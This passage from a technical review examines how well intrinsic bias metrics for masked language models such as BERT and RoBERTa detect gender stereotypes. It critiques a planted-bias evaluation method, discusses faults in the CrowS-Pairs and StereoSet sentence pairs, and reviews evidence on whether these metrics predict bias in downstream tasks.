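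The gender results are the closest to the 2023 study. An asterisk marks a change that was not significant.

| Model | CPS, after stereotypes | AUL, after stereotypes | AULA, after stereotypes | CPS, after anti-stereotypes | AUL, after anti-stereotypes | AULA, after anti-stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 65.27 | 57.63 | 60.69 | 33.21 | 50.00* | 53.44* |
| RoBERTa | 61.07 | 55.73 | 56.11 | 37.79 | 33.59 | 40.08 |
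| Distilled BERT | 69.08 | 53.82 | 53.82 | 33.59 | 41.22 | 39.69 |
| Distilled RoBERTa | 64.12 | 65.27 | 65.27 | 38.93 | 37.40 | 39.69* |

In seven of the eight comparisons, CPS moved further from 50 in the right direction than AULA did. The first row counts most against the 2023 ranking because it covers the same version of BERT that Kaneko and colleagues used. After that model was trained on anti-stereotypes, CPS shifted a lot, AUL did not change, and AULA moved slightly in the wrong direction.

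The design has its own weaknesses. The copies were trained on most of the sentences later used to score them, so a formula could do well by picking up memorised text. This may favour CPS and the four more successful formulas, which hide words, because the copies were trained to fill in blanks in these same sentences. The copies also represent only two extremes, so the experiment can show whether a measure gets the direction of a change right, but not whether it tracks gradual increases. The experiment did not test SSS or TBS. Zalkikar and Chandra have an interest in their own formulas too, but not in whether CPS beats AULA.

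They also repeated a version of the human-annotation test on the uncased BERT and on RoBERTa. On each model, at least one of their preferred formulas matched the annotators' judgments better than AUL and AULA did. They counted a pair as biased if at least three of the six annotators did and most of those agreed on the type of bias, which left only 58 unbiased pairs to compare with 1,450 biased ones. With so few unbiased pairs, an area under the curve near 0.6 has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. That margin is larger than the gap between AUL and AULA in the 2022 results, although those came from a different split of the pairs.

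### Stability and calibration

A test by Liu bears on the relative ranking of CPS and AUL. Liu drew random subsets of CrowS-Pairs, from 30% to 80% of the pairs, and checked whether BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT kept their order from least to most biased. The order changed at two of the six subset sizes (30% and 60%) under CPS, and at every size except 80% under AUL.

This is weaker evidence against AUL than it appears, because BERT and ALBERT had similar AUL scores to begin with, 52.92 and 53.25, so a small disturbance was enough to reverse their order. Under CPS they were 1.7 points apart. The experiment tests stability, and a stable measure can still be inaccurate. The results still suggest caution about scores based on few pairs. The 262 gender pairs make up only 17% of CrowS-Pairs, a smaller share than the smallest subset Liu tried.

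*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) drops the CPS formula even for the CrowS-Pairs dataset, citing concerns about calibration, meaning how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. It instead scores each pair by the probability of the words that differ, much as SSS does. This choice conflicts with the ranking in the 2023 paper, where CPS leads SSS in three settings and ties with it in the fourth, but it is a methodological preference and not a test of which formula detects bias better.

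## Whether the planted bias is the bias the measures are meant to detect

Kaneko and colleagues change how many male and female sentences a model trains on, but SSS, CPS, AUL and AULA measure how often the model rates the stereotypical sentence in a pair as more likely. Suppose a copy of the model trained only on male sentences rates "He is an engineer" as more likely than "She is an engineer", and "He is a nurse" as more likely than "She is a nurse". Only the first result matches the stereotype, so the copy scores 50 on these two pairs, the value that is supposed to mean no bias.

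### How a male lean can cancel out

Let $q$ be the share of pairs in which the male sentence is the stereotypical one, and let $p$ be the probability that the model prefers the male sentence, whatever the pair is about. The model picks a stereotypical male sentence in a share $qp$ of all pairs and a stereotypical female sentence in a share $(1-q)(1-p)$. Its score is therefore

$$100\,[\,qp + (1-q)(1-p)\,]$$

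| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.3 | 66 | 50 | 34 |
| q = 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| q = 0.7 | 34 | 50 | 66 |

As the model leans further towards men, the score can rise, fall or stay put, and only the make-up of the pairs decides which.

This is a simplified model, because a real one would prefer "he" more often for engineers than for nurses. To allow for that, let the probability of preferring the male sentence be $p + d$ where the stereotype is male and $p - d$ where it is female, so that $d$ is the strength of the model's stereotypes. The score then becomes

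$$100\,[\,qp + (1-q)(1-p) + d\,]$$

With $q = 0.5$ this equals $50 + 100d$ for any value of $p$, so a balanced set of pairs separates stereotyping from a general lean towards men. That is useful in a measure of stereotypes, but it would make the measure look poor when tested against $r$. Fine-tuning may also change $d$, but there is no obvious reason for $d to rise steadily with $r$, since at either extreme of $r$ the fine-tuning text mentions only one gender.

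Kaneko and colleagues don't explain how they handled the direction of the bias. They expect an accurate measure to indicate a bias towards men in the male-heavy copies, yet in the appendix they define all four scores by the stereotypical sentence. They probably used those scores unchanged, because the correlation between SSS and $r$ was 0.31 at most. If they had counted male sentences instead, SSS should have followed $r$ closely, since it compares the gendered words directly and the probabilities of "he" and "she" followed $r$ closely in their check.

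A correlation depends on how steadily a score moves, not how far, so even a slight imbalance in the pairs could produce a coefficient near 1 or −1 if nothing else affected the score. But with $q = 0.48$, the score would fall by only 3.2 points as $p$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, and other effects of the retraining could easily hide a change that small.

The value of $q$ for the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs therefore matters a good deal, but Nangia and colleagues give the split only for the whole dataset. In 1,290 of the 1,508 pairs, the more stereotypical sentence is about the disadvantaged group, and in the other 218 it is about the advantaged group. If the gender pairs followed the same pattern, with women as the disadvantaged group, $q$ would be about 0.145. The score would then fall from 78 to 22 as $p$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, and the correlations with $r$ would be negative, but all the published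 correlations are positive. Either the gender pairs have a different split, or Kaneko and colleagues reversed some scores, or something other than a general male lean moved the scores. Kaneko and colleagues could have reported $q$, because the dataset has a direction label for every pair, according to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open software.

Some of the gender pairs don't contrast men with women. In one pair from the copy of CrowS-Pairs on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, both sentences are about a man, who is getting "gender treatment" in one and "religious counseling" in the other.

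Some scores do measure the bias that the 2023 method plants. In *What is Your Favorite Gender, MLM?*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024) take ordinary sentences with a single gendered word and swap that word, turning "The waitress came over" into "The waiter came over". Their Strict Bias Metric is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the male version. In the notation above, this is $p$, so nothing cancels. They also warn that applying different scoring metrics to the same dataset often flips the results.

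The planted bias can reasonably be defended, since a model that expects "he" in every occupation is biased in an ordinary sense of the word. But Nangia and colleagues designed CPS to ignore this kind of general preference. In 2022, Kaneko and Bollegala likewise treated the sensitivity of SSS to common words as a flaw, yet in 2023 Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki treated an imbalance in word frequency as the bias that a good measure should detect. The imbalance may well both cause bias and distort scores. In that case, a high correlation with $r$ can't distinguish a measure that detects the bias from one whose scores are distorted by the imbalance.

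### Why the template score may do badly by design

TBS has a more specific problem. For one occupation, its formula can be rearranged as

$$\log\frac{p_{tgt}(\text{he})}{p_{tgt}(\text{she})} - \log\frac{p_{prior}(\text{he})}{p_{prior}(\text{she})}$$

The first ratio comes from "___ is a programmer" and the second from "___ is a ___". If training on male sentences multiplies both ratios by the same factor $k$, then $\log k$ appears in both terms and drops out. Here is a case with invented numbers, where $k = 4$:

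| | "he" / "she", occupation visible | "he" / "she", occupation hidden | TBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.25 | log 3 − log 2 ≈ 0.4 |
| Male-heavy copy | 0.90 / 0.075 | 0.80 / 0.10 | log 12 − log 8 ≈ 0.4 |

For a programmer, "he" has gone from three times as likely as "she" to twelve times as likely, but the score hasn't changed. A version of TBS that worked exactly as intended could therefore have zero correlation with $r$. Real fine-tuning is unlikely to shift both ratios equally, which may be why the observed coefficients, from 0.09 to 0.25, are a little above zero.

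Kaneko and colleagues read these low figures as a sign that TBS is inaccurate, but the figures are equally consistent with TBS working correctly. The planted-bias test therefore adds little to the other reasons for distrusting templates. Kaneko and Bollegala point out that artificial sentences don't reflect how people use words, and that someone has to choose the stereotypical terms in advance.

Kaneko and colleagues allow for such objections by inviting others to plant a different bias and advising against relying on the correlations alone. This is a fair defence of the method, but not of the 2023 ranking, which depends entirely on the one kind of bias they planted.

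### Planting stereotypes instead

Anantaprayoon and colleagues took up this option by planting mistakes in the training data of models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The correct label in their examples is always "neutral", because a nurse playing tennis, for instance, could be a man or a woman. The stereotyped mistakes labelled the nurse sentence as implying that a woman is playing tennis and as contradicting that a man is, and the other mistakes swapped these labels. Half of the 30,000 training examples were mistakes, and only $r$, the share of mistakes that were stereotyped, varied. The other half were correctly labelled examples about occupations with no strong stereotype.

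Their bias score averages three shares:

$$s = \frac{e_p + c_a + (1 - n_n)}{3}$$

Here $e_p$ is how often the model predicts "follows" when the gender matches the stereotype, and $c_a$ is how often it predicts "contradicts" when the gender goes against it. For occupations without a stereotype, $n_n$ is how often it correctly predicts "neutral". The older measure, Fraction Neutral, counts every prediction other than "neutral" as bias.

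If each copy reproduces its training labels, $e_p$ and $c_a$ both equal $r$ and $n_n$ equals 1, so the new score is $2r/3$, which rises linearly with $r$. Fraction Neutral stays at 2/3 as $r$ changes, because the model is wrong on two of the three equally large test sets whatever the direction of its mistakes.

The near-perfect correlations of the new score fit this. The correlations for Fraction Neutral were −0.263 in English and −0.535 in Chinese, and none could be calculated in Japanese because the score never changed. Anantaprayoon and colleagues suggest that the negative values came from slight drops in a score that barely moved. The same could happen to the sentence-pair measures if the male lean mostly cancels out.

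This experiment plants exactly what the new score counts, so a high correlation was close to guaranteed. The result is good evidence that the score can distinguish stereotyped mistakes from other mistakes, but weak evidence of how well it would rank ordinary models. A comparable test for the five intrinsic measures would keep the numbers of male and female sentences equal and vary how often engineers are men and nurses are women. Zalkikar and Chandra ran a test closer to this by training models on the stereotypical or anti-stereotypical half of CrowS-Pairs, and AULA did not perform best in it.

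### Faults in the sentence pairs

The phrase "without using human annotated examples" in the 2023 paper's title applies only to the standard, where $r$ replaces the annotators' verdicts. As Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge, SSS, CPS, AUL and AULA still use sentence pairs that people wrote and labelled. A good formula could therefore have a low correlation because the pairs are poor.

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues had already raised serious doubts about the pairs in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), which identified 22 kinds of pitfall in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Some concern what counts as a stereotype, and others careless or inconsistent wording. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025) discusses one of these pitfalls, which is that the anti-stereotypes in CrowS-Pairs are usually just negations or contrasts of stereotypes and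 so don't represent well the stereotype-free sentences that people naturally write.

Kaneko and Bollegala replied to the critique in 2022. They kept the two datasets because these were the most widely used, and argued that their test against annotators accounted for the faults by separating out the disputed pairs. In one disputed pair, the person who "loved participating in historical reenactments" is Eugene in one sentence and LaShawnda in the other, and only two annotators saw a racial stereotype.

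This safeguard works for stereotypes that hardly anyone holds, but less well for badly constructed pairs, because annotators can agree that a pair expresses a stereotype even when its two sentences make a bad comparison. The 2023 method also drops the safeguard, since it doesn't use the annotators' counts, and Kaneko and colleagues don't mention removing the disputed pairs.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested how much the faults matter. An expert checked 462 gender items from the two datasets for the pitfalls in the 2021 critique and for pairs whose stereotypical and anti-stereotypical labels should be swapped. Such pairs were common, especially in CrowS-Pairs, and each swap also changes $q$. The expert rewrote the items so that only gender varied within a pair and dropped those that could not be fixed, such as "House burglars/Women have likely murdered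 people with their bare hands", which left 410 items.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar then used the pseudo-log-likelihood to score 19 masked models on both datasets and compared the resulting rankings. The Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.325 with the original items and 0.447 with the edited ones. Roles and behaviours make up 53.5% of the edited CrowS-Pairs items but only 22.0% of those from StereoSet. When they also gave equal weight to four types of stereotype (personality, attitudes, roles and behaviours, and physical characteristics), the correlation rose to 0.667. With 19 models, many of them variants of one another, the increase from 0.325 to 0.447 could be chance. But the formula was the same for both datasets, so the disagreement between them must come from the items.

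Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, note that researchers tend to publish a bias metric and a dataset as a package, although most metrics can run on many datasets. They give the example of a metric for how easily one can extract gender from a model's internal representations. Across models trained to predict occupations, it explained 57% of the variation in an extrinsic measure when both used the same biographies, but only 2.5% when they computed the metric on a different dataset. They advise holding either the metric or the dataset fixed while varying the other.

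By that standard, the comparison of SSS, CPS, AUL and AULA is sound if all four used the same pairs, but it would need repeating on a second dataset. The comparison with TBS is weaker because TBS differs from the rest in both formula and data, and either could explain its last place.

### Does a better score predict harm?

Even a measure that detected stereotypes perfectly might not predict what happens when people use the model. Orgad and Belinkov prefer extrinsic measures for this reason. If a job-screening system picks out qualified men more reliably than qualified women, the harm is clear, but the consequences of a skewed association inside a model are not.

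In 2022, Kaneko and colleagues found weak correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic measures across 28 models and three tasks. The tasks were guessing occupations from biographies, rating how similar two sentences are, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. An asterisk marks a significant result.

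| Task | SSS | CPS | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | −0.02 | −0.17 | −0.20 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.53* | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| Inference | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.30* |

Only two of the nine correlations are significant. SSS and the sentence similarity task, with a correlation of 0.53, rank about 76% of model pairs in the same order. AULA and the occupation task, with a correlation of −0.20, do so for about 40%. Kaneko and colleagues computed these intrinsic scores before fine-tuning the models on the tasks. When they recomputed the scores afterwards, only the correlation between SSS and sentence similarity remained significant, and it had dropped to 0.38.

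AULA came first in the 2023 ranking, but here SSS has the highest single figure and the highest average. The comparison is imperfect because SSS used StereoSet, while CPS and AULA used CrowS-Pairs. It does show that the measure that best follows the planted bias may not be the one that best predicts behaviour on a task.

The task data may be part of the explanation. Kaneko and colleagues found that extrinsic bias scores rose during fine-tuning in both the original and debiased versions of two models. The training text for the inference task has 139,575 masculine words and 55,588 feminine ones. If models pick up bias from such text, an intrinsic score could accurately measure a model's bias before fine-tuning and still predict little about its bias afterward.

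Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, removed one possible cause of the mismatch by using the same stereotypes for both kinds of test. The stereotypes concern LGBTQ+ people and come from a survey of that community. One test scored sentence pairs with the CPS formula, and the other measured whether a model inferred, for instance, "James is a danger to children" from "James is queer". Across 18 versions of BERT and RoBERTa, the sentence-pair score explained at most 33% of the variation in any of eight inference scores. After debiasing on news text, one large version of BERT improved from 70.69 to 58.52 on the sentence pairs but worsened from 63.22 to 79.50 on inference.

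The inference scores are not a gold standard either. Only five of the 28 pairings among the eight scores had an $R^2$ above 0.5. Felkner and colleagues conclude that neither approach is better in all cases, and recommend combining both with tests of the system in actual use.

CrowS-Pairs is still used for newer language models. *MASCRDM* (2026), which presents a system for managing compliance risks during training, scores each sentence by adding up the log probabilities of all its words from left to right. The sum includes the gendered words, so it brings back the frequency problem that CPS was meant to avoid.

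In current chat models, measured bias also depends on how the question is put. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, converted existing benchmarks into two formats. The isolated format asks about one person at a time ("Should the school hire Mary?"), and the comparative format forces a choice ("Who should be hired? A: Mary, B: James"). They scored the preference for one side from −1 to 1, with 0 as parity. On gender items from the benchmark RedditBias, Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of 0.75 towards the stereotype in the comparative format and a gap of 0.13 in absolute value in the isolated format. The pattern held across 19 models and tended to be stronger in larger ones. The two formats did not differ significantly when the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer.

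Marcuzzi and colleagues classify CrowS-Pairs as an isolated test because the model handles each sentence separately, so a neutral score wouldn't rule out skewed choices when a model has to pick between a man and a woman.
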